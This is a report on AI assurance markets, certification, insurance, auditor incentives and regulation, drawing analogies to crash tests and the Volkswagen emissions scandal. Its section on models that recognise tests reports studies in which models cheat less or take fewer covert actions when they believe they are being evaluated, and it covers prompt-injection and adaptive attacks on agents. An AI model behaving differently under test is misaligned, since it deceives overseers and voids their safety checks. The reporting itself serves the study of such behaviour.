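Several certificates for AI now exist, but they differ from crash ratings in what they cover and in who pays.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who checks | How often | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS small overlap test | How a car protects people in one kind of crash | IIHS, with insurers' money | Once for each design | Four grades |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | A certification body that the organisation pays | Usually every year, with a full reassessment every three years | Certificate or none |
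| AIUC-1 | An AI agent's behaviour and the controls around it | An auditor that the scheme's owner has approved | At least every three months | Certificate or none, plus a long report |

ISO/IEC 42001 does not measure a product's behaviour, as Suprema's certificate for access control showed. AIUC-1, a standard created by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closer to doing so. AIUC sells certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. Fieldguide (2026), a certified maker of audit software, says testers run thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. Sensiba, an auditing firm, adds that AIUC updates the standard every quarter. These updates make it harder for a developer to prepare for one fixed test.

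Customers can't tell from the certificate alone which of two certified agents is better. They would need to see the detailed report, which runs to about 100 pages according to Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, the outline of a podcast with staff from AIUC and the audit firm Schellman. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists certified products in a registry. But a developer has to apply for certification, so a fragile agent may be missing from the list, whereas Mercedes-Benz and Audi had no such way to keep their poor ratings out of the news.

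In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. The two organisations call their joint offering the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a widely used type of report in which an independent accountant assesses a company's controls over its information systems. The AICPA is also consulting the public on revised criteria for SOC 2 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Many companies already ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, so the partnership could make agent testing a routine part of purchasing.

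The same month, the British standards and certification body BSI launched three schemes, covering high-risk biometric systems, the performance of large language models and the management of product risks (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). The language-model scheme is the most like a crash test because it concerns how the product performs. That scheme would help buyers choose between models if BSI scored them all on the same tasks.

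FAR.AI's leaderboard already works more like a crash rating than any of these certificates do, because it compares models under identical conditions and publishes weak results as well as strong ones. But it covers only a few kinds of catastrophic misuse, and most customers worry about other things when they choose an agent.

### Do certified products sell better?

Vendors seem to think that a certificate helps them win customers. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the company said in November it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn one. BlackLine sells to finance departments, so it might offer an invoice agent. The announcement suggests that BlackLine expects customers to value certification, but it doesn't show whether they pay more for it or whether BlackLine's agents became more robust.

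Despite its faults, the dealer survey for Volvo is a more direct test than an announcement. A similar study of AI could compare sales of agents before and after certification with sales of similar uncertified agents. Vendors with good products and large sales teams are probably the first to apply for certification, so the study would need to account for that.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers could charge less to cover robust agents, but at the moment many are moving towards not covering AI at all.

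Most older business policies don't mention AI, so they may cover its mistakes by default. Insurers call this silent cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers and is unrelated to the ISO behind ISO/IEC 42001, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. Insurance Journal (2026) describes them:

- The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel, if they arise from generative AI.
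- A narrower one removes only personal and advertising injury.
- The third removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products and completed work.

According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition of generative AI covers any system that learns from data and can create "content or responses". An agent built on a language model would almost certainly qualify.

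A payment to the wrong account causes no injury or property damage, so a general liability policy would not usually cover it anyway. The company would instead try to claim on its cyber, crime or professional liability insurance. The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" exclusion that removes almost any use of AI from professional, directors' and fiduciary liability cover. Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders, argues that cyber or property insurance may still cover a business interruption that involves AI.

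Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use the new exclusions. One lawyer told Insurance Journal that most will probably adopt some version quickly, but that a few may cover AI for an extra premium. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market in which many policies still don't mention AI. The law firm Fenwick compares this with the early days of cyber insurance, when insurers first excluded the risk from ordinary policies and later sold separate cover for it.

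Exclusions can give customers more reason to buy a robust agent. Suppose a fragile agent causes average losses of $30,000 a year and a robust one $10,000. If a policy that is silent on AI covers the losses from either, the customer gains little from the better agent. If the policy excludes AI, the robust agent saves the customer $20,000 a year. But customers must know about the exclusion, and Erin Kenneally, whose company sells data to insurers, argues in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that most do not.

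A premium based on each agent's record would create the same $20,000 difference and also protect the customer from a ruinous loss, but insurers don't yet have the data to set one. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI hardly appear.

Collecting the data could take years. If 2% of companies with fragile agents and 1% of those with robust agents make a claim each year, an insurer with 100 customers of each kind would expect two claims from the first group and one from the second. Chance could easily reverse that order. With 1,000 customers of each kind, the insurer would expect 20 and 10, a much clearer difference, but by the time it had that many, developers would probably have replaced the models.

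Tests could fill the gap, since thousands of simulated attacks reveal failures much faster than customers' claims do. This is why AIUC's combination of certificates and insurance is attractive. Harbor, a start-up with a different approach, raised $10 million to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Because Harbor would pay for the failures it misses, it has a direct reason to build a better monitor.

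The exclusions do hurt research funding. Car insurers fund crash tests because they pay for crashes. An insurer that has excluded AI from its policies saves nothing when AI becomes safer, so it has no reason to fund an equivalent of IIHS for AI agents.

### When the audited firm pays

Without an insurer to pay for testing, the developer usually hires its own auditor. Suppose an auditor charges $50,000 a year and expects to keep a customer for five years. If the auditor fails the customer's agent in the first year and the customer leaves, the auditor loses $200,000 in later fees. A lenient auditor keeps that income unless someone discovers that the agent should have failed, and developers with fragile agents will look for lenient auditors.

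The conflict is worse if the auditor also sells advice, because it may be judging its own work. PwC UK (2025) launched an AI assurance service alongside its existing advice on AI risks and controls, and describes the two as distinct.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord requires outside assessments without defining who may conduct them or what independence means. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships, use defined criteria and have their work independently reviewed. The criticism could still be right even though Schellman sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter qualifications.

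AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors and sells the certificates, so it earns more when more companies pass. But if it also bears part of the insured losses, it loses money when a fragile agent passes. By contrast, independent national bodies such as UKAS approve the auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, although the audited company still pays the auditor.

### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether different incentives make auditors more honest. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their licences every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their licences for false reports.

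Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 for a typical textile plant. Some auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on 473 factories. They randomly put about half into a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

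1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

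Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system reduced false passes by 80%, to roughly 6% of audits. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from a better choice of auditors.

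Factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between readings. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the repeat visits. Evidence from the second year suggests that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

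An effect this large could change research incentives. In the earlier certificate example, developers did better by faking once a fragile agent had more than a 25% chance of passing. If that chance fell from 29% to 6%, investing would become the better choice. The comparison is rough because the Gujarat figures are shares of all audits, and a factory over the limit had a higher chance of a false pass.

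### The same system for AI auditors

A regulator, an accountants' body or a group of large customers could run a similar system for AI. Developers would pay into a fund, and the fund would assign and pay the auditors. A second team would repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the tests, and auditors would earn more if the second team got similar results.

Audits of ordinary tasks are fairly easy to recheck. If an auditor reports that an agent handled 980 of 1,000 invoices correctly, a second team can rerun 200 of them. It should find about 196 correct, and would rarely find fewer than 190 by chance alone. A result of 180 would be strong evidence that the first report was wrong or that the developer had changed the agent.

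Attacks are harder to recheck because two honest teams can disagree, as FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute did over GPT-5.6. A fund that cut an auditor's pay for every disagreement would penalise auditors for bad luck. The fund could instead ask the second team to repeat the attacks in the first report and then try a few new ones. It would penalise only false claims and obvious omissions.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Few firms can test a frontier model properly, and developers will want to limit how many outsiders get access to it. With only three or four qualified teams, a developer would often get the same auditor, who might be tempted to be lenient in the hope of other work from that developer. Banning auditors from selling advice to companies in the scheme would reduce that temptation.

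Honest reports would achieve less without a regulator willing to act on them. The factories cleaned up because the regulator could shut them down over a bad reading. The White House accord provides neither independently chosen auditors nor penalties. Large customers could penalize the maker of an ordinary product, such as an invoice agent, by refusing to buy it.

### Demand without regulation

British policy has relied mainly on the market to create demand for AI assurance. In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government counted 524 companies in the British assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It suggested that this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down. That would require growth of about 30% a year.

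Independent auditors make up only a small part of this market, which also includes developers that check their own systems. The totals measure how much companies spend on assurance, not whether they reward suppliers for better results. The same amount could go towards documents or tests.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, examined demand for AI assurance in a July 2025 report. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*, the institute interviewed people who work in AI assurance as governments were losing interest in new rules. It found that companies have some commercial reasons to pay for assurance, which can help them avoid the embarrassment of a public failure, win customers' trust and reassure investors.

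The interviewees thought these reasons gave companies too little incentive to adopt assurance without regulation, and especially without clear liability for harm. One who worked on certifying AI audits thought that compulsory audits would be the most direct way to build the profession. People who sell audits would benefit from such a requirement. The interviewees disagreed about who should write the standards, and several suggested that their own organisation was in the best position to do it.

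The institute's own example is the three-point seat belt, which a Volvo engineer designed in 1959. Volvo let other carmakers use the patent, and British law required new cars to have seat belts from 1965. But drivers did not have to wear them until 1983. A company's invention can spread through the market and still need a law before most people benefit.

The institute also suggested that governments could subsidise certification. In the certificate example, a free test would double the advantage of building a robust agent over selling a fragile one without a certificate, from 5 to 10. But the test would also be free for developers who submit fragile agents and hope to pass, so it would not discourage them.

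## When do assurance requirements fail or backfire?

Even an honest auditor can certify a bad product if it behaves differently during the test than in normal use. Requirements can also reduce the amount of safety work a developer does, keep new firms out of a market, or tie an industry to an old method. Better-written rules can reduce most of these problems, but not all.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

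From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could recognise an official emissions test. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and weakened them in normal driving. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars had the software, including some Audis and Porsches. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

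The test was easy to recognise because a car in a laboratory runs on rollers, follows a published schedule of speeds, and needs no steering. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's list of the signals the software used, including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had run, and the air pressure.

Researchers exposed the problem without looking for fraud. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) wanted to tell European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in real driving, so a team at West Virginia University measured exhaust on American roads. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) reports that one car exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20. ICCT published the results in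 2014 and informed Volkswagen, the EPA and California's regulator. The regulators investigated, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its cars contained the software.

In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, or about $7,300 per car. Even this penalty deters cheating only if the company thinks regulators are likely enough to find out. If honest controls would have added $500 to the cost of each car, cheating would pay whenever the company put the chance of detection below about 7%. Testing cars only in the laboratory kept that chance low. In the earlier certificate example, software that cheats on the test would raise *q*, the chance that a bad product passes, to nearly 1.

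### From the laboratory to the road

Volkswagen committed fraud, but TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) concludes that excessive diesel emissions involved every manufacturer. For a long time, new generations of diesel cars in Europe emitted more nitrogen oxides on the road even as legal limits tightened. Precise limits and an official test therefore failed to make the cars cleaner on the road, much as the first small overlap test left the passenger's side of some cars weak.

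The European Union responded by phasing in a road test that used portable instruments (ICCT, 2016). From January 2016, new types of diesel car had to take the test, but only for monitoring. From September 2017, road emissions could be at most 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, or 168 milligrams. The plan in 2016 was to lower the multiple to 1.5, or 120 milligrams, by January 2020, but a later regulation lowered it to 1.43, or about 114 milligrams.

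ICCT's *New Real-Driving Emissions regulation* warned that diesel cars could still emit three or more times the laboratory limit. It recommended testing cars in a wider range of driving conditions and spot-checking randomly chosen cars, and estimated that these changes could bring emissions down to 96 milligrams by 2022.

Later TU Dresden results, based on roadside measurements of passing cars across Europe between 2013 and 2023, show that nitrogen oxide emissions from new diesel cars fell almost to the level of petrol cars. TU Dresden credits the road tests. Other things also changed in those years, but tighter laboratory limits alone had not achieved this. Regulators can therefore prevent much of this kind of failure by testing products in realistic conditions that the maker cannot predict.

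### AI models that recognise tests

An AI model can also behave differently in a test without anyone programming it to. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness." The term does not imply that the model is conscious.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. The researchers showed each model 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. The more answers pointed to a test, the higher the record's score. A random test record scored higher than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's range of closed models, the newest did best.

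*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

This ability weakens a test only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they did otherwise. But *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research in which behavior did change. The model took more covert actions when the experimenters suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and fewer when they added reasoning about being in a test.

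Newer models may react more strongly to being told that they are being tested. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that invited cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with one task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

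Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, the model's internal activity suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped one of its choices. As cheema points out, these percentages don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

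### What test recognition does to a certificate

Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example of how a certificate could mislead. Suppose a rule allows a model to act deceptively in at most 10% of tasks. A model that does so in 5% of tests passes. But if its rate is 20 percentage points higher in real use, it acts deceptively in 25% of tasks, far over the limit.

More tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because they would only measure the 5% more precisely. Adding real tasks would reveal it only if the assessor reports the results for tests and real tasks separately. With equal numbers of each, a model that always obeys a rule in tests and never in real use has the same average as a model that obeys it half the time everywhere.

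A model that completes a dangerous task in a test is capable of that task, whether or not it recognised the test. Test recognition is much more likely to undermine a claim that a model rarely misbehaves. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, adds that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of evaluation awareness the researchers measured. A certificate might state, for example, that the model can recognise the test but that the assessor found no resulting change in its behaviour.

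One outside evaluator declined to give an opinion on a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the tests. Declining was honest, but if a law required a certificate before release, the evaluator would face strong pressure to give a verdict anyway.

For common tasks, the remedy is to check performance in real use too, as with diesel cars. An auditor of an invoice agent could check 1,000 test invoices and 1,000 randomly chosen real payments. If the agent made 5 errors in the test and 50 in real use, the auditor would know that the test was misleading, even without knowing why.

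This approach does not work for rare and dangerous behaviour, because nobody can responsibly wait to see whether a model helps with a real biological attack. Vishwarupe and colleagues also note that some tasks exist only as tests, so there is no real use to compare them with. Another option is to adjust the model's internal activity. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then used this method to make it behave in the test as it did with real users. But outside auditors often lack the access this requires, and the method may not work on models that were not trained for the experiment.

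Penalties are also less effective here than they were against Volkswagen, because a company can decide not to write cheating software but may not know that its model has learned to behave differently in tests. A penalty can give the company a reason to look for such behaviour, but not a reliable way to remove it. Better rules can therefore reduce this problem for everyday mistakes, but cannot yet solve it for the rarest and most serious ones.

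### How a weak rule can lower safety

A requirement can also lead developers to do less safety work than they would have done without it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this could happen with two firms. An upstream developer builds a general-purpose model with some level of safety, then a downstream firm adapts it for customers and can make it safer. Safer products bring in more revenue, and the firms agree on how to share it before either invests.

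Suppose they share it equally. Let *u* be the safety that the upstream developer provides and *s* the safety of the final product. Revenue equals *s*, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds:

*upstream profit* = *s*/2 − *u*²

*downstream profit* = *s*/2 − (*s* − *u*)²

Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25 of safety, because any more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final product has a safety level of 0.50, and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

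Now suppose a regulator requires the downstream firm's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.40, which is below its current level of 0.50. If the upstream developer invests nothing, the downstream firm must now provide all 0.40 itself. It still makes a profit of 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04, so it stays in the market. The upstream developer receives 0.20 without spending anything, more than the 0.1875 it earned before. It therefore stops investing, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

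| Rule | Upstream safety | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Final product at least 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Final product at least 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Upstream model at least 0.50, final product at least 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, a minimum below 0.375 has no effect, and one between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. A minimum above 0.50 raises safety unless it is so strict that the firms leave the market. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum will backfire whenever costs follow this pattern and both firms get a share of the revenue. The range of harmful minimums widens as the upstream developer's share grows.

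Rules on both firms can double safety and raise each firm's profit. The firms could not achieve this by promising each other to invest more without a legal minimum to make the promise credible, because once the upstream developer had provided 0.50, the downstream firm would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the promised 0.50.

### Why another model gives a different answer

In Tsoy's model of travel agencies that share one AI provider, a weak rule on the agencies changes nothing and a strict one increases safety. Laufer and colleagues reached a different result, which Tsoy attributes to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

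The timing of the bargain seems especially important. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the firms fix their shares before they invest, so the upstream developer gets none of the money that a safer AI model may save the downstream firm. Once a rule guarantees a minimum level of safety, the upstream developer can leave the work to the downstream firm. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards, so it can charge for part of what a safer AI model saves each agency on its own safety work. A stricter rule makes the provider's work more valuable because the agencies would otherwise have to do more themselves.

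No one has measured the effects of an AI rule guided by either model, so the choice between them depends on how developers set prices. Backfiring is less likely if developers can charge more for a more robust AI system than if customers pay a standard price regardless of safety.

This risk is relevant to Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems, whose developers often build on another company's model. The strictest rules for the underlying models mainly concern catastrophic risks, so they may give model developers little reason to reduce everyday errors. Regulators could avoid the problem by setting minimum safety standards for both the model developer and the company building on the model, or a high enough standard for the final product. For the second option, they would need to know how safe products would be without the rule.

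### Delay and the cost of entry

Producing evidence takes money and time, and much of the cost is the same for a large firm as for a small one. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would cost more than $1 million at ordinary computing prices. Recovering $1 million would take $1 from each customer at a company with a million paying customers, but $1,000 from each at a start-up with 1,000.

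Delay can be even more expensive for the first firm to use a new method. The assessor has no precedent to follow, so the firm has to help work out what counts as good evidence. Airbus had to negotiate with aviation authorities before it could replace tests with proofs, while later companies could follow DO-333. If a new product would earn $2 million a month and the first firm waits six months longer for approval than its imitators will, the extra delay costs that firm $12 million and gives its rivals time to catch up.

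The American drug law of 1962 shows that these costs can be large, although Peltzman's estimate probably exaggerated them. The effect on AI is harder to measure. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the EU's estimate of the savings from relaxing its digital rules as simplistic and one-sided. A full estimate would also have to count the failures the rules prevent.

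Uncertainty adds to the burden. Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that postponing the AI Act's duties did not fix their design. Developers still lack finished standards, and a start-up may not know whether it needs one conformity assessment or several. Few of the outside organisations that carry out assessments under EU law, called notified bodies, are qualified to cover all the rules that can apply to one product. Raposo observes that this uncertainty favours companies with the lawyers, money and time to deal with it.

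The EU also offers sandboxes, in which companies can develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith is safe from administrative fines, but not from liability for harm. Raposo doubts that this protection is enough to attract many participants. The amended law creates an EU-wide sandbox that gives priority to smaller companies, but member states now have until August 2027 to set up their own.

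Clearer rules and shared test facilities can lower these costs, but they can't eliminate the delay, because some evidence, such as a run of 3,000 invoices without an error, takes time to collect.

### Can governments regulate AI development?

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, accepts that governments can regulate how companies use AI, for example in lending or medicine, but doubts that they can control the development of frontier models worldwide. Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, but a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone with access to the finished model can copy it in seconds.

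Countries would also have strong reasons to break an international agreement, since AI brings military power as well as better medicine and higher productivity. A developer that disliked one country's rules could move elsewhere or publish its model. Koonin expects mandatory pre-release safety tests to work poorly because models have so many uses and the technology changes so fast. Even a simple record-keeping requirement could turn into what Koonin calls "compliance theater".

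These are strong arguments against relying on one country's rules to keep dangerous models from existing, but they are weaker against a condition of sale. Volvo, a Swedish company, had to meet American exhaust limits to sell cars in America. Similarly, an AI developer could not escape an American bank's requirements by moving abroad. Publishing a model is harder to deal with, because criminals will use it even if it is uncertified.

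Koonin also wants governments to fund interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models. Koonin thinks the market supplies too little of it because the benefits are spread widely. If so, an assurance requirement alone may not bring in funding for the research that would make later requirements easier to enforce.

### Could outside assessment help small firms?

Soder and Oueslati (2025) argue in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that compulsory outside assessment of large models would help small companies. A carmaker is usually powerful enough to demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up that builds on a large AI model usually has to accept the developer's terms. The start-up then takes a legal and reputational risk if nobody independent has checked the model.

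If 1,000 small firms each spent $20,000 testing the same model, they would spend $20 million in total, mostly on repeating one another's work. A single outside assessment for $1 million would save up to $19 million, and the model's developer could easily afford it. This example is hypothetical, since Soder and Oueslati give no figures for the savings.

The firms would still have to test their own products. An assessment of the model behind an invoice agent would not show whether the agent reads a particular supplier's invoices correctly. The assessment could also be a serious expense for a small company that develops its own general-purpose model. Soder and Oueslati expect regular demand to attract more assessors and bring prices down, which would help such companies most because they can afford fewer in-house experts. That is plausible, but prices will take time to fall.

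Whether an assurance requirement protects large firms from competition depends partly on who must pay for the required evidence. Small firms suffer most if every downstream firm has to test the underlying model separately. If the model's developer pays for one assessment and shares the results, small firms may find it easier to enter the market.

### Standards that outlive their methods

A standard that prescribes a method can stay in force after better methods appear. The draft aviation standard for machine learning already leaves out techniques that leading AI developers use.

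Tests can go out of date even faster. In 2025, researchers chose five questions for measuring evaluation awareness, partly because the questions worked well on GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues later found that these questions understated some newer models' ability by up to 0.08 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. If a standard had prescribed those five questions, some models would have seemed easier to test reliably than they were.

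Numerical thresholds also become outdated. The EU AI Act, for example, sets its systemic-risk threshold at 10²⁵ training calculations. If developers learn to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation, a model that once needed 3 × 10²⁵ calculations will need only 3 × 10²⁴ and will fall below the threshold, though it is just as dangerous.

Regulators can require results instead of specific methods and review the tests regularly. But they can't write a good test for a technique nobody has invented yet, so standards will always lag behind new techniques to some extent.

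### When an update cancels the certificate

A certificate applies to the version the assessor tested. If every update voids it, developers have a reason to update less often. Suppose a developer improves its agent every month and each certificate costs $100,000. Certifying every update would cost $1.2 million a year. Releasing two large updates a year instead would save $1 million, but customers might wait up to six months for a fix that was already finished.

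Volkswagen's repairs show how long approval can take. The EPA and California had to approve changes to the cars' emission systems before Volkswagen could use them as official fixes. They approved the first in January 2017 and the last on the EPA's list in July 2018, almost three years after the first violation notice. Engineering and legal settlements took up some of that time. The checks also served a purpose, since the regulators rejected one proposed repair for Passats with manual gearboxes.

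Allowing every update without a new check would create the opposite problem, because a developer could certify a careful version and then replace it with a cheaper one. Assessors can instead repeat only the tests whose results a change could affect. If a developer changes the layout of an invoice agent's approval screen, the old results for reading invoices should still hold. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the assessor has to rerun those tests, but can keep any proof about the separate software that limits payments.

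## How could a requirement be written to reward technical progress?

Developers will invest in robustness if a better system gains them something that extra paperwork would not. Most proposals would create this incentive by requiring developers to prove that a system is safe before selling it. Others would have licensed private regulators do part of the regulating, or would pay developers for good results instead of penalising them for bad ones.

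### Limits that tighten on a schedule

A regulator or a large buyer can start with a limit that many developers already meet and announce the dates when it will tighten. Developers then know what to aim for and how long they have. The later limits can force developers to create new technology if they meet the conditions that made limits on car exhaust work, including a measurable target and a believable penalty.

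Suppose a bank wants invoice agents to resist malicious instructions. A tester sends an agent *n* hostile messages, and the agent passes if none of them succeeds. If each message has a chance *p* of succeeding, the agent passes with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. As with the 3/*t* rule, 95% confidence that *p* is below 1% requires a test that an agent with a rate of exactly 1% would pass no more than 5% of the time:

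0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* = 299

For a limit of 0.1%, the same calculation gives 2,995 messages. The bank might announce this schedule:

| Stage | Limit on successful attacks | Messages in the test | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 5% | 59 | 74% | 94% | 99% |
| Year 3 | 1% | 299 | 22% | 74% | 97% |
| Year 5 | 0.1% | 2,995 | Almost 0% | 5% | 74% |

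An agent with a true rate of 0.5% is within the limit for year 3 but would usually fail the test, so developers have a reason to do much better than the limit. The bank could make the test fairer by lengthening it to 473 messages and allowing one success. It would have the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, and an agent with a true rate of 0.1% would pass 92% of the time instead of 74%.

These figures assume the trials are independent. If a tester writes 30 attacks and rewords each one ten times, all ten versions of an attack may succeed or fail together. The 300 messages would then count as only 30 trials, and if none succeeded, the tester could conclude only that the attack success rate is below about 9.5%.

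The figures also hold only for a fixed mix of attacks. Suppose 90% of the test messages are crude requests that work 0.1% of the time, and 10% have instructions hidden in an attachment and work 5% of the time. The average is 0.59%, which is within the 1% limit. Once fraudsters discover that attachments work better, they will send only those, and the rate will rise to 5%.

Attackers also learn from each attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences using attacks that adapted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

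The bank could set a second limit for attackers who adapt, based on how long experts take to break the agent. It might require the agent to withstand 10 hours of expert attack in year 1, 40 in year 3 and 160 in year 5, with new experts each time. The fixed test would still be useful as a check after every update because it takes little effort to run.

Nobody knows how fast robustness can improve, so a schedule set years ahead may prove too easy or impossible. Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, instead bases energy-efficiency targets on the best product already on sale. If the best invoice agent in year 1 let through one attack in 500, that rate could become everyone's limit in year 3. The leader would benefit because its rivals would have to catch up. But developers could keep the limit loose by agreeing not to outdo one another, which is roughly what the US government accused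 carmakers of doing in the 1960s.

The limits can also depend on capability instead of dates. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared standards that would require developers to show adequate safeguards at each new capability threshold before going further. Capability would be judged partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Capability thresholds would suit a field that moves at an uneven pace. However, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass. Until these are settled, developers can't tell which research would help.

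### Safety cases for frontier models

A safety case for a frontier model has to cover thousands of uses. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four arguments that the developer could make:

- The model is not capable of causing a disaster.
- The controls around the model would prevent one.
- The model is capable of causing a disaster but can be trusted not to.
- AI advisers that have themselves proved trustworthy judge the model to be safe.

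A safety-case requirement can become more demanding without anyone rewriting it. Once a model can carry out a serious cyberattack, its developer can no longer argue that the model is incapable of one, and instead needs evidence about the controls on the model or the model's behaviour. If that evidence doesn't exist, the developer has to fund research to produce it or hold the model back. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to produce safety cases, and that governments consider using them to judge compliance with future rules.

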